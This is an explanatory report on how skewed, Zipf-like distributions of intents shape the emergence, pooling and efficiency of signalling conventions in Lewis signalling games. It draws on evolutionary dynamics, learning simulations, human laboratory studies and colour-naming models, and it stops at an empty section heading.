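# How skewed intent frequencies shape conventions in multi-agent communication games

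## What is a communication game, and what does a skewed distribution of intents mean?

A communication game is a small model of how two parties come to understand each other. A sender has something to convey and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and has to work out what the sender meant. The signals mean nothing at the start and can acquire meaning only through play. The philosopher David Lewis introduced such games in his book *Convention* (1969), prompted in part by an old puzzle about how people without a language could have agreed on one. Computer scientists now train neural networks on the same games, in research they call emergent communication.

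In most of this research, everything the sender might need to convey is equally likely. Outside the laboratory, people need to convey a few things constantly and most things rarely. That imbalance can change which signals agents settle on. It can also make agents appear to communicate when they haven't settled on any signals.

Different papers call the thing to convey a state, a meaning, an input, a concept or a goal. This report uses "intent" for all of them, and "prior" for the probability of each intent before anyone sends a signal.

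### Two fords and two flags

Suppose a scout on a hill can see which of two fords, the upper or the lower, is safe today. A party of travellers in the valley can't see the river but can see the scout, who has a red flag and a blue one. The scout raises a flag, and the party walks to a ford. If that ford is safe, both get a reward of 1; otherwise both get 0. This game has two intents, two signals and no conflict of interest.

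The scout has four possible strategies: red for upper and blue for lower, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The party also has four ways of responding. Of the sixteen combinations, two succeed every time, one with red for the upper ford and one with blue for it. Lewis called such a combination a signalling system, in which every intent has its own signal and the receiver always understands it. Two more combinations fail every time because the party reads each flag backwards. In the remaining twelve, the scout always raises the same flag, the party always walks to the same ford, or both. If the two fords are safe equally often, these combinations succeed half the time.

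Agents can find a signalling system without foresight. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the usual learning rule with urns. The sender keeps one urn per intent, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver keeps one urn per signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for its intent and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs that act. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. Early successes are luck, but each one makes the same choices more likely next time, so the first few draws can tip the pair towards one system or the other.

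Red has no natural connection to the upper ford. If the scout and the party both swap the flags in their strategies, every round has the same outcome as before. This is true for any number of intents, and according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* it is why Lewis offered these games as a model of purely conventional meaning. When there are as many signals as intents, every way of pairing them one to one is an equally good signalling system, so there are 2 systems for two intents, 120 for five, and more than 3.6 million for ten.

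Lewis's general account of convention follows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention, on his account, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Drivers keep right because other drivers do, but keeping left would work as well if everyone did it. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis also required common knowledge (everyone knows the convention, knows that everyone knows it, and so on), which a pair of urns can hardly have. Studies of artificial agents need only the core idea of a shared mapping between intents and signals that works because both sides use it, even though another mapping would have worked as well.

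If the upper ford is the safe one on two days out of three, the signalling systems are as arbitrary as before, since swapping the flags still changes nothing. But a combination that conveys no information can now succeed most of the time. Of the twelve uninformative combinations, the six that always take the party to the upper ford succeed two times in three, and the other six succeed one time in three.

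### The Zipf distribution

Researchers who want a skewed prior usually take a Zipf distribution, which carries the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. It ranks the N intents from commonest to rarest and gives the intent of rank k the probability

p(k) = (1/k^α) / Σ(1/j^α), with j running from 1 to N.

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how steeply they fall from one intent to the next. At α = 0, every intent is equally likely. At α = 1, the second intent comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. From here on, α is 1 unless the text gives another value. With five intents, the terms 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 add up to 2.283, and dividing each by this sum gives the prior 0.438, 0.219, 0.146, 0.109, 0.088. Later examples reuse these five numbers.

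| Number of intents | Each intent, uniform prior | Commonest intent, Zipf prior | Rarest intent, Zipf prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.00013 |

As the number of intents grows, the most common intent's share of rounds shrinks, but it becomes a larger multiple of the share a uniform prior would give it. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the prior in the bottom row, where the ten most common intents make up about 39% of all rounds and the rarest five hundred together make up about 9%.

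Skew also leaves less information to communicate. The standard measure is entropy, the average amount of information needed to identify the intent. Five equally likely intents have an entropy of 2.32 bits, while the five-intent Zipf prior has 2.06 bits because the receiver can partly predict the intent before getting a message.

One reason to choose this distribution over other skewed ones is that, according to Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, it is a good proxy for many distributions that human activity produces. It also ranks the intents without ties, which their agents require. The best-known evidence for it comes from words. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, interprets the law of word frequencies as fundamentally a result of how often people need to express each meaning. In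 support, Piantadosi cites a comparison of basic vocabulary across 17 languages, in which a word's meaning predicted its frequency fairly well. The names of months, planets and chemical elements also follow the pattern, and in these categories the world largely determines what needs a name.

Other findings in the same review weaken the inference from word frequencies to intent frequencies. Vulgar synonyms for a single thing also have roughly Zipfian frequencies, so how often people need to express a meaning can't be the only cause. And when Piantadosi asked 25 people to write a story about eight invented aliens, telling them only the aliens' names, the frequencies of the names were also near-Zipfian. The Zipfian distribution of words is therefore decent evidence that some intents are much more frequent than others, but weaker evidence that intent frequencies are themselves Zipfian.

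Even for words, Zipf's law fits only loosely. Piantadosi estimated rank and frequency from separate parts of a large collection of American English, so that their chance errors would not be correlated, and found systematic departures from the curve even among the 25 most common words. A simple law still accounted for nearly all the variation, hence the label "near-Zipfian". Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to 31,075 texts from the online library Project Gutenberg. A power law in the share of words that occur at least n times passed a statistical test for about 40% of the texts, and a power law in the share that occur exactly n times passed for 15%. The third version, which follows from drawing each word independently from a power law over ranks, fitted almost none of the texts, although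 it is the closest of the three to how a simulation draws its intents.

An exponent of α = 1 is also too high. Chaabouni and colleagues measured exponents between 0.81 and 0.92 for the thousand most common words of English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. With those exponents, the most common of 1,000 intents would have a probability of roughly 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.13 at α = 1. Frequencies also change with the topic. In Piantadosi's example, "Dallas" is more likely to come up in a conversation about Lyndon Johnson than in one about Carl Sagan. A simulation with a single fixed prior therefore represents an average over many conversations, and perhaps no particular one. The Zipf distribution is still a usable stand-in for "a few common, many rare", but a result that held only at α = 1 would be suspect.

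### Naming the intent or picking it out

Signalling games are the most common set-up in emergent communication. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of artificial languages from emergent communication experiments, reports 43 papers that use small variations on these games, based on a brief and admittedly incomplete search. Signalling games come in two main kinds.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees only the signal and must produce the intent from among all possible intents. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, for example, the receiving network must name one of 1,000 intents. When the intents are complex objects such as images, the experimenter may instead score how close the receiver's output is to the original, as *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) does.

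In a discrimination game, the receiver sees a handful of candidates and tries to pick the correct one. The others are called "distractors". In the plain version, which *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses, the correct candidate is identical to what the sender saw.

How much a poor convention lowers accuracy depends on the game. If the two rarest intents in the five-intent prior share a signal, the receiver in a reconstruction game does best to name the likelier one. It then always gets the rarest intent wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.088. In a discrimination game with one distractor, drawn from the other four intents in proportion to their probabilities, the shared signal does harm only when one of the two rare intents is the target and the other is the distractor. This happens in about 2% of rounds, and the receiver guesses correctly in half of them, so accuracy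 falls by about 0.01. A discrimination game with skewed intents can therefore leave agents with almost no reason to tell rare intents apart, unless the experimenter picks the distractors some other way.

### Strategies, channels and partners

Agents are "pooling" when they use the same signals for different intents, so the receiver cannot tell those intents apart. Pooling is total when the signals carry no information, as with a scout who always raises red, and partial when they carry some, as with the two rare intents above. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found that evolution is more likely to produce pooling as the frequencies of the intents become more unequal.

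A receiver can also ignore the signal. With the majority-class strategy, it always names the most common intent, so its accuracy equals that intent's probability, which is 0.438 under the five-intent prior. With prior matching, it names each intent as often as that intent occurs, so its accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.281. Both figures are frequency-weighted accuracy, which draws the test intents from the prior. Uniform accuracy counts every intent equally, and both strategies score 0.2 on it. Chaabouni and colleagues trained on the skewed prior but measured uniform accuracy by testing each intent once.

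Signals that cost nothing to send are called "cheap talk". On a costly channel, signals differ in cost, and the cost counts against the sender's reward. In Bullard and colleagues' 2021 paper, a robot signals by walking to a square on a grid while a camera records where it stops, and every step uses energy. One convention is better than its relabellings only when signals differ in cost and the intents are skewed. Suppose one signal takes one step and another takes three. If two intents are equally common, the robot walks two steps on average whichever way it assigns them. If one intent comes up two times in three, the average is 1.67 steps when that intent gets the short walk and 2.33 when it gets the long one. A convention favoured in this way is less arbitrary than the scout's flags, and some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree.

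Self-play tests agents with the partner they trained with, while cross-play pairs a sender with a receiver from a separate training run. Suppose two pairs trained under cheap talk have each settled at random on one of the 120 signalling systems for five intents. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will understand each other in one round out of five on average, however skewed the prior. If the prior is skewed, the receiver would do better to ignore the message and always name the most common intent. A cross-play score can therefore be well above chance even when the agents don't understand each other. In Bullard, Meier and colleagues' *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), one score of about 34% with ten intents was no better than naming the most common intent every time.

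A skewed prior can affect a convention in several ways. It may determine whether agents signal at all or pool and, where signals are scarce, which intents get their own. It may affect how long each intent's signal is, how much effort it takes to send, and whether it is compositional, meaning that parts of the signal consistently stand for parts of the intent. When signals take effort to send, a skewed prior may also give agents a basis for coordinating with partners they have never met. Finally, it raises the blind baseline, the best score a receiver can reach without the signal by using everything else it knows, which makes communication harder to distinguish from guessing.

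## Can a skewed distribution stop a signalling convention from forming?

A skewed prior can stop a convention from forming even in the smallest game, with two intents, two signals and two acts. In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but he later took this back, partly because of the effect of a skewed prior in this game.

### Why pooling can persist

Go back to the two fords, but imagine a large population of scouts and a large population of travelling parties, who meet at random. Each scout has a fixed way of raising flags and each party a fixed way of responding. Only the share of scouts or parties using each strategy changes. The usual model of this change is the replicator dynamics:

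growth of a strategy's share = its share × (its payoff − the population's average payoff)

Under the replicator equation, if a tenth of the parties use a strategy that earns 0.9 while the average party earns 0.8, that strategy's share at first grows by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per unit of time. In biology, the payoff stands for offspring, but the equation can also describe people who copy whoever is doing well. It has no randomness, and a strategy that nobody uses never appears.

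Suppose first that the two fords are safe equally often, every party ignores the flags and walks to the upper ford, half the scouts always raise red, and the other half always raise blue. Everyone earns 0.5. If a few parties start going to the upper ford on red and the lower ford on blue, they still earn 0.5. But if a few scouts also start raising red for the upper ford and blue for the lower, the parties that heed the flags earn slightly more than 0.5 and become more common, which in turn rewards the informative scouts. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, proved that with equal probabilities almost every starting mixture of strategies ends in a signalling system. A starting mixture picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

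If the upper ford is now the safe one nine days out of ten, parties that always walk there earn 0.9. A newcomer that heeds the flags still earns only 0.5 against these scouts, because half always raise red and half always raise blue, so the flag sends it to the wrong ford half the time. It would earn 1 with an informative scout, but there are too few of those. If the remaining scouts stay evenly split between red and blue, heeding flags earns more than always walking to the upper ford only when more than 80% of all scouts use the matching system. For a common intent of probability p, this share must exceed 2p − 1, which is zero at 50/50 and a fifth at 60/40.

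The population is then in a pooling equilibrium, since no scout or party can do better by changing strategy alone. Huttegger proved that whenever the two probabilities differ, a non-negligible set of starting points leads to states like this one. His simulations suggest that when one intent is almost certain, nearly as many starting points lead to no signalling as to signalling. However, the loss from pooling shrinks as pooling becomes more likely. Perfect signalling would add 0.4 to the average payoff at 60/40 but only 0.1 at 90/10.

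### The ends and the middle of the line

This game has many pooling equilibria. As long as every party walks to the upper ford, a scout's payoff doesn't depend on which flag it raises, so any mix of red-only and blue-only scouts is an equilibrium. These mixes form a line, from all scouts raising red to all raising blue.

At the red end, every scout raises red, so a party that goes to the upper ford on red and the lower ford on blue always goes to the upper ford and earns 0.9 like everyone else. If a few scouts start raising blue when the lower ford is safe, this party earns slightly more than 0.9. The new scouts also gain whenever they meet such a party, so the two strategies spread together. The blue end is unstable for the same reason, but there the opposite signalling system takes over.

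Between the ends of the line, a party using either signalling system misreads one group of scouts. Even if 95% of the scouts always raise red, a party that follows the flags goes to the lower ford whenever its scout is one of the other 5%, and its average payoff falls to 0.86. A few informative scouts can't make up that loss. Interior points therefore resist small invasions, and the middle of the line resists them best.

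Although pooling under the replicator dynamics is stable against a single small disturbance, nothing in the payoffs stops the mix of scouts from drifting along the line. Huttegger points out that a series of small chance changes could carry the mix to one end of the line, where signallers can invade.

### What restores signalling

One way to test this weakness is to add mutation, so that a small fraction of each strategy's offspring switch to a random strategy. Outside biology, mutation can stand for experiments or mistakes. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, worked out what happens when mutation rates are small. If red-only scouts are the majority, more scouts mutate away from that strategy than into it. Since no party heeds the flags, selection doesn't counteract this. The line of equilibria collapses to a single point, where the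 scouts' strategies are equally common.

If scouts and parties mutate at the same rate, the point where pooling is strongest is unstable when the common intent has a probability below about 0.789. Nearly every starting population then evolves towards a signalling system, with small deviations caused by mutation. Above that threshold, the pooling point attracts nearby populations, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

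Unequal mutation rates move this threshold. Let r be the receivers' mutation rate divided by the senders'. Pooling loses its hold when

r > 2(2p − 1)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The right-hand side approaches 2 as p approaches 1, so if receivers experiment twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable however skewed the prior. This is because receivers who experiment with heeding the signals make informative signals worthwhile for senders, while mutation among senders keeps pushing them back towards an even mix. In the full game, the evidence that nearly all populations then end up signalling is partly numerical, since Hofbauer and Huttegger did not prove that there are no other resting points.

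In *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, Brusse and Bruner (2017) simulated the replicator dynamics without mutation and slowed down one side at a time. Signalling became more likely when receivers adapted more slowly, and less likely when senders did. Fast receivers abandon the signals before enough senders have become informative, whereas slow receivers give senders time to adjust to the existing mix of responses. So it helps if receivers keep trying new responses, but not if they switch quickly to whichever response currently has the highest payoff.

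Meeting one's own kind also helps. Skyrms considered a single population in which everyone plays both roles and the prior is 80/20. With assortment e, a strategy with share s meets itself with probability s + e(1 − s) instead of s. A rare signaller therefore meets another signaller with probability of about e and earns 1. The rest of the time it meets a pooler from the middle of the line. It then earns 0.8 as a sender, because the pooler always acts on the common intent, and 0.5 as a receiver, for an average of 0.65. Poolers earn 0.8. Signallers come out ahead when

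e + 0.65(1 − e) > 0.8,

which requires e above 0.43. Skyrms puts the switch at about 0.45. Assortment this strong is a lot to ask of strangers, but less of individuals who deal mostly with their neighbours or with a small social circle.

Both requirements grow with skew, as the table shows. The middle column uses Hofbauer and Huttegger's formula, and the last column repeats the assortment calculation above for other priors.

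| Probability of the common intent | Receivers' mutation rate needed, as a multiple of the senders' | Assortment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.96 |

### Rare intents with high stakes

So far every success has had a payoff of 1. If some successes are worth more than others, each intent contributes its probability times its payoff to the average payoff. In Hofbauer and Huttegger's model, these products, rescaled to add up to 1, replace the probabilities.

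Suppose the lower ford is safe only one day in ten, but finding it on that day is worth 9, while finding the upper ford on the other days is worth 1. Probability times payoff is then equal for the two fords (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so the game behaves as if both were safe equally often, and almost every starting point leads to signalling. With a little mutation, the payoffs needn't offset the skew exactly. If mutation rates are equal and the prior is 90/10, a payoff for the rare intent about 2.4 times that for the common one is enough.

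Skyrms gives the example of predators, which may rarely appear but do great harm to an animal that ignores them. However, very high stakes can bring pooling back, with the rare intent as the default. If success on the rare intent is worth 81, the products of frequency and payoff are 0.9 and 8.1, so the weights are 10/90. Receivers can then do well by always acting as if the predator were there. A study that varies only frequency and rewards every intent equally therefore can't show whether agents will neglect a rare intent that matters a great deal.

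Receivers may also have a safe option that pays moderately well whatever the intent, which Brusse and Bruner call a "hedgehog" strategy. With equally likely intents, this option draws some populations away from signalling once it pays more than 0.5. At such payoffs, increasing the skew at first makes little difference to how often signalling evolves, then makes it more likely until the common intent's probability equals the safe payoff. Beyond that point, more skew makes signalling less likely, as in the ordinary game. So a skewed prior usually hinders signalling, but the effect depends on the receiver's other options.

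### Do finite populations escape in the long run?

The replicator dynamics assume an effectively infinite population. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, studied a finite one. From time to time each agent revises its strategy, usually by copying the most successful agent and occasionally by mutating. As the mutation probability approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time sharing a maximally efficient language. This seems to be a good reply to the pessimistic results, because it makes pooling temporary.

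The theorem assumes a uniform prior, so it doesn't cover skewed distributions, but its main argument seems to carry over. Suppose everyone pools, always raising red and always walking to the upper ford. One agent then mutates so that it raises blue when the lower ford is safe and walks to the lower ford when it sees blue. Nobody else raises blue, so the mutant is never misled, and nobody else heeds its flag, so it does as well as everyone else. The others may then copy it by chance. This is true whatever the probabilities of the two intents. Once everyone uses a signalling system, any lone mutant does worse than the rest, so at least two mutations are needed to dislodge the system. Leaving pooling is therefore easier than returning to it, even with a 90/10 prior.

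Pooling can survive mutation in Hofbauer and Huttegger's model because steady mutation keeps the senders evenly mixed, in the middle of the line. In the finite model, mutations are so rare that copying makes the whole population uniform before the next one occurs. This puts a pooling population at one end of the line, where it is easiest to invade.

The finite result also concerns the share of time over an unlimited run. It puts no bound on how long a population might pool before the right mutation appears and spreads, so it gives little assurance that agents trained for a fixed number of rounds will stop pooling in time.

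### Three intents

With three intents, signalling can fail even when all three are equally likely. Agents may use one signal for two of the intents and the other two signals as synonyms for the third. They then succeed two times in three, and neither side can improve by changing alone. Skyrms reports that in Kevin Zollman's simulations of the replicator dynamics, 4.7% of runs ended in this kind of partial pooling and the rest reached signalling systems.

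Mutation seems to keep populations from getting stuck in partial pooling, at least when the prior is uniform. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, found that the partial-pooling states they could analyse become unstable when senders and receivers mutate at similar small rates. They conjecture that with unequal priors some populations would still fail to reach signalling, because one act is a better guess than the others when signals are uninformative, which can make it worthwhile to ignore the signals.

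Individual learners have more trouble than evolving populations. With two equally likely intents, the urn learners described earlier almost certainly reach a signalling system. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) notes that this has been proved. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) gave the same kind of learner three intents and varied the prior, with 100 runs of a million rounds for each prior. The last column of the table is calculated from Barrett's reported success rates.

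| Prior | Runs that reached a signalling system | Other runs, by approximate success rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% at 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 69% | 31% at 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 42% | 58% at 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 12% | 80% at 0.80, 8% at 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 63% at 0.90, 37% at 0.80 | 0.86 |

A Zipf prior over three intents is about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, which falls between the third and fourth rows. So an ordinary amount of skew is enough to make these learners usually fail. Most of the failures are partial. For example, when the most common intent has probability 0.6, a success rate of 0.8 means the agents communicated that intent and one of the others. In the last row, the 37% of runs with a success rate of 0.8 did no better than always naming the most common intent.

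Much of this doesn't show up in average success, which is the same in the third and fifth rows even though 42% of runs reached a signalling system in one and none did in the other. In the first row, the agents captured 96% of the possible improvement over a receiver that always names the most common intent, compared with about 32% in the last row.

Barrett cautions that a run can fall short of a success threshold while still converging on a signalling system. Learners get less practice with rare intents, so some of the runs that failed under heavy skew may only have needed more time. But when Barrett ran a game with four equally likely intents for up to 100 million rounds, a substantial share of runs still failed, so more time was not enough, at least in that game.

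Skew makes pooling possible, but the learning rule determines whether agents get stuck there, so a different rule may prevent lasting failure. In Barrett's tests with four equally likely intents, 78% of runs succeeded under the basic rule, and 99% did when a failure also removed a ball of the type just drawn. Randomly distorting the agents' memory of past successes eliminated lasting failures. Barrett tested these remedies only under uniform priors, and removing balls might help less under skew, since a pair that pools at 90/10 fails in only one round out of ten. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proved that a learner that chooses through a sequence of yes-or-no decisions always reaches an optimal signalling system, for any prior and any number of intents, provided there are as many signals as intents.

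### People in the laboratory

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had students play the game for money. Each session had six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles throughout, and the computer paired them afresh every round. The sender saw a symbol such as @ or ! and sent one of two other symbols, and the receiver guessed what the sender had seen. Both then learned what had happened in their own pair, but not in the others. The experimenters didn't tell anyone how likely the sender was to see each symbol, so that receivers would have to learn from experience that it pays to always guess the more common one. Each condition lasted 60 rounds.

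| Condition | Groups | Groups that reached a signalling system or came close |
|---|---|---|
| Two intents, 50/50 | 4 | 4 |
| Two intents, 70/30 | 8 | 7 |
| Two intents, 90/10 | 8 | 4 |
| Three intents, equally likely | 10 | 3 |

In the 50/50 groups, most participants were following a shared system by round 30. Seven of the eight 70/30 groups succeeded, averaging about 90% correct in the last ten rounds. In the eighth, the receivers guessed the more common intent regardless of the signal and were right about 70% of the time, as the theory predicts for pooling.

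Only one of the four failures at 90/10 was a clear case of pooling. In two more, receivers tended to guess the common intent whichever signal they got. In the last, senders mostly used the same signal for both intents, but receivers still responded differently to the two signals and would have done better to ignore them. Bruner and colleagues had to look at the participants' choices to establish this, because a group that communicates fairly well and a group that only guesses can both score around 90%.

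The trend goes in the direction the theory predicts, but it rests on few groups. If skew made no difference between the 70/30 and 90/10 conditions, chance would put at least four of the five failures in the 90/10 condition about one time in seven. Some groups may also have run out of time, which is a simpler explanation than stable pooling and one that Bruner and colleagues raise. At 90/10, a sender sees the rare intent only about six times in 60 rounds. The three-intent groups were still improving when their sessions ended, and none had settled into pooling or partial pooling.

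Bruner and colleagues also simulated reinforcement learners in the same set-up. The learners took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best possible payoff with two equally likely intents and 43,993 rounds with three. They had even more difficulty with two unequal intents than with three equal ones. People showed the opposite pattern. Signalling emerged in 11 of the 16 groups with two unequal intents but in only 3 of the 10 groups with three equal ones. Bruner and colleagues suggest that the participants, being language users, were already inclined to treat signals as meaningful. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of how a convention could arise among agents that have never had one.

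## Which intents get a signal of their own when signals are scarce?

In the games above, pooling could persist even though there were enough signals for every intent. With fewer signals than intents, some pooling is unavoidable, and the prior determines which intents the agents can confuse with the least loss.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Take a reconstruction game with m signals and more than m intents, in which only an exact answer earns a reward. A receiver that gives one answer per signal can name at most m different intents. Every other intent fails whenever it comes up, whatever the sender does. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the total probability of the intents the receiver names, and this total is largest when they are the m most common:

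highest possible accuracy = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(m), with the intents ranked from commonest to rarest.

Agents reach this ceiling by giving each of the m most common intents its own signal and using any of those signals for the rest. With two signals and the five-intent Zipf prior, the ceiling is 0.438 + 0.219, or about 0.66.

| Intents | Signals | Ceiling, uniform prior | Ceiling, Zipf prior | Majority-class strategy, Zipf prior |
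|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Under a skewed prior, a few signals can achieve much of the possible accuracy, but each new signal adds less than the one before. With five intents, the second signal adds 0.219 to frequency-weighted accuracy and the fifth only 0.088, whereas under a uniform prior each adds 0.2. Uniform accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it weights all intents equally. It is 0.4 whenever the receiver correctly names two of the five intents, even if they are the two rarest.

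If the sender always uses the same signal for the most common intent, the receiver does best to name that intent when it gets that signal. The second signal can still go to the wrong intent. Suppose the receiver names only the first and third intents, for an accuracy of 0.58. Neither agent can improve by changing alone, since the second intent fails whichever signal the sender uses. But the sender loses nothing by switching the second intent to the third one's signal, and the receiver then gains by naming the second intent instead of the third. A little random drift can therefore correct this mistake.

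The remaining intents can be grouped in any way without lowering the score below the ceiling. With five intents and two signals, each of the three rarest can share either signal, so there are eight possible groupings, and all score 0.66. They no longer score the same once a vague or slightly wrong answer earns some credit.

### Precise words and broad words

The economists Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, studied a case in which a vague signal costs effort but doesn't cause failure. A salesman learns what a client's problem is and describes it to an engineer, using one of at most K words that they have agreed on. If the word covers several possible problems, the engineer has to work out which one the client has. This takes more effort the more problems the word covers. The best code minimises the average effort:

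average cost = Σ (how often word k comes up) × d(number of intents word k covers),

where d is any increasing function.

Crémer and colleagues proved that in the best code, broader words cover rarer intents. Otherwise the pair could save effort by swapping a common intent in a broad word with a rare one in a narrow word. Intents of similar frequency therefore share a word. If each intent added to a word also adds at least as much effort as the one before, broader words are used less often overall, with exceptions due to rounding.

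The most common intent doesn't always get its own word, however. Take the five-intent prior again, with two words and a cost equal to the number of intents covered by the word used. If the most common intent has a word to itself, the other word must cover four intents, and the average cost is 0.438 × 1 + 0.562 × 4 = 2.69. If one word covers the two most common intents and the other covers the remaining three, the average cost is 0.657 × 2 + 0.343 × 3 = 2.34. Yet in the exact-answer game, the second code does worse, with an accuracy of 0.58 instead of 0.66. With a steeper prior (α = 2), the most common intent gets its own word under either payoff.

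A more unequal prior never raises the cost of the best code. With five intents and two words, for example, the cost is 2.34 under the Zipf prior and 2.6 under a uniform one. Whether skew makes extra words more valuable depends on how many words there already are. Under either prior, the cost is 5 with one word and 1 with five. Going from one word to two saves more under the Zipf prior (2.66 versus 2.4), but going from two to five saves less (1.34 versus 1.6). Crémer and colleagues proved this pattern in general. Skew therefore makes it more worthwhile to have some code rather than none, but less worthwhile to extend that code to a complete one.

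They also considered two salesmen who meet different mixes of problems and report to the same engineer. If all three can learn only K words, they do best with a single code fitted to the average of the two salesmen's priors, weighted by how many clients each sees. An intent that one salesman meets constantly may then get only a broad word because the other hardly ever meets it. Crémer and colleagues admit that their result, which rules out even partly separate dialects, is "too strong". The result depends on everyone having the same hard limit on vocabulary.

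All these results identify the best code, but they don't show that agents would find it, because the model assumes the organisation can choose its code.

### When near misses count

So far, any two intents could share a word, but a colour word covers a range of neighbouring shades. Crémer and colleagues showed that when intents have a natural order like this, the broader of two adjacent words is used less often and covers intents that are rarer on average.

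A similar pattern appears when the receiver's answer earns partial credit for being close. Suppose the scout has nine signals for the depth of a river, which can be anything up to two metres. The river is less than a metre deep eight times as often as it is deeper, and all depths within each half are equally likely. The loss is the square of the receiver's error. If the scout divides a one-metre stretch evenly among n signals, the average loss there is proportional to 1/n². The best division is therefore the one that minimises

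(8/9) / a² + (1/9) / b², with a + b = 9,

where a is the number of signals for shallow water and b the number for deep water. The answer is six and three. Shallow water gets finer distinctions, but only twice as many signals for eight times the frequency. Partial credit thus protects rare intents from complete neglect, because a single signal for all deep water would produce large errors.

### Colour naming and communicative need

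Colour names let us test these ideas on human languages. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used data for English and the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. The prior in their model is "communicative need", or how often speakers need to convey each colour.

In the model, a speaker who sees a chip has in mind a fuzzy region around it, in a space where distance roughly matches perceived difference. The speaker then chooses a word, and an ideal listener infers the colour from the word and the prior. If M is the colour the speaker has in mind, W the word and U the actual colour, the lexicon has two properties, both measured in bits:

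- Its complexity, I(M;W), is the amount of information the word carries about what the speaker has in mind.
- Its accuracy, I(W;U), is the amount of information the word gives the listener about the actual colour.

With a single word for everything, both are zero. With a separate word for every chip, both are as high as they can be. An efficient lexicon minimises

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U),

where β, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy is worth relative to simplicity. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. The best lexicons for different values of β form a curve that marks the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

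In the river example, the number of signals was fixed, so extra signals for shallow water had to come from deep water. Here the number of words isn't fixed, so frequency has a subtler effect. Suppose two groups of colours are so different that no word covers both. Apart from a constant, complexity and accuracy are then averages of the two groups' values, weighted by how often each group comes up. The best lexicon overall combines the best lexicon for each group, so doubling the need for every colour in one group doesn't divide that group more finely. In the information-bottleneck model, need matters mainly among colours close enough to share a word, where it shifts the boundaries between words. Such cases are common because most languages in the survey have only a few broad colour terms.

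The survey's languages come close to the curve, with a best-fitting β of only about 1.03. To check that this fit wasn't trivial, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its colour categories around the hue circle. In 93% of cases, the real language scored better than all its variants. They also compared three priors. In the table, the shortfall is the average distance from the optimum at the best-fitting β. The dissimilarity measures how much the real naming pattern differs from the optimal one, with 0 meaning that they are the same.

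| Prior in the model | Shortfall | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from naming data | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Uniform | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Estimated from photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With a uniform prior, 98% of the languages are still more efficient than all their rotated variants. The structure of colour perception therefore explains much of their efficiency without any differences in need. A skewed prior makes the model's categories much more like real ones, but only when the prior comes from the naming data. The prior from photographs, which is independent of those data, does no better than the uniform one.

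The model also makes a mistake that a better prior may not fix. It predicts that the simplest lexicons will have a yellow category before black, white and red, but the simplest languages in the survey have black, white and red and no dominant yellow. The same error appears under the uniform prior, and Zaslavsky and colleagues link it to the irregular spread of the chips in colour space.

Another difficulty is that the model averages all the speakers of a language into one. *The color communication game* (2023) notes that speakers of the same language differ considerably in how they name colours, which seems at odds with an efficient shared code. Inconsistent naming can be efficient in the information-bottleneck model, since the best lexicons have soft boundaries. But averaging hides whether speakers share one soft convention or different speakers use different sharp ones.

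### How should need be estimated?

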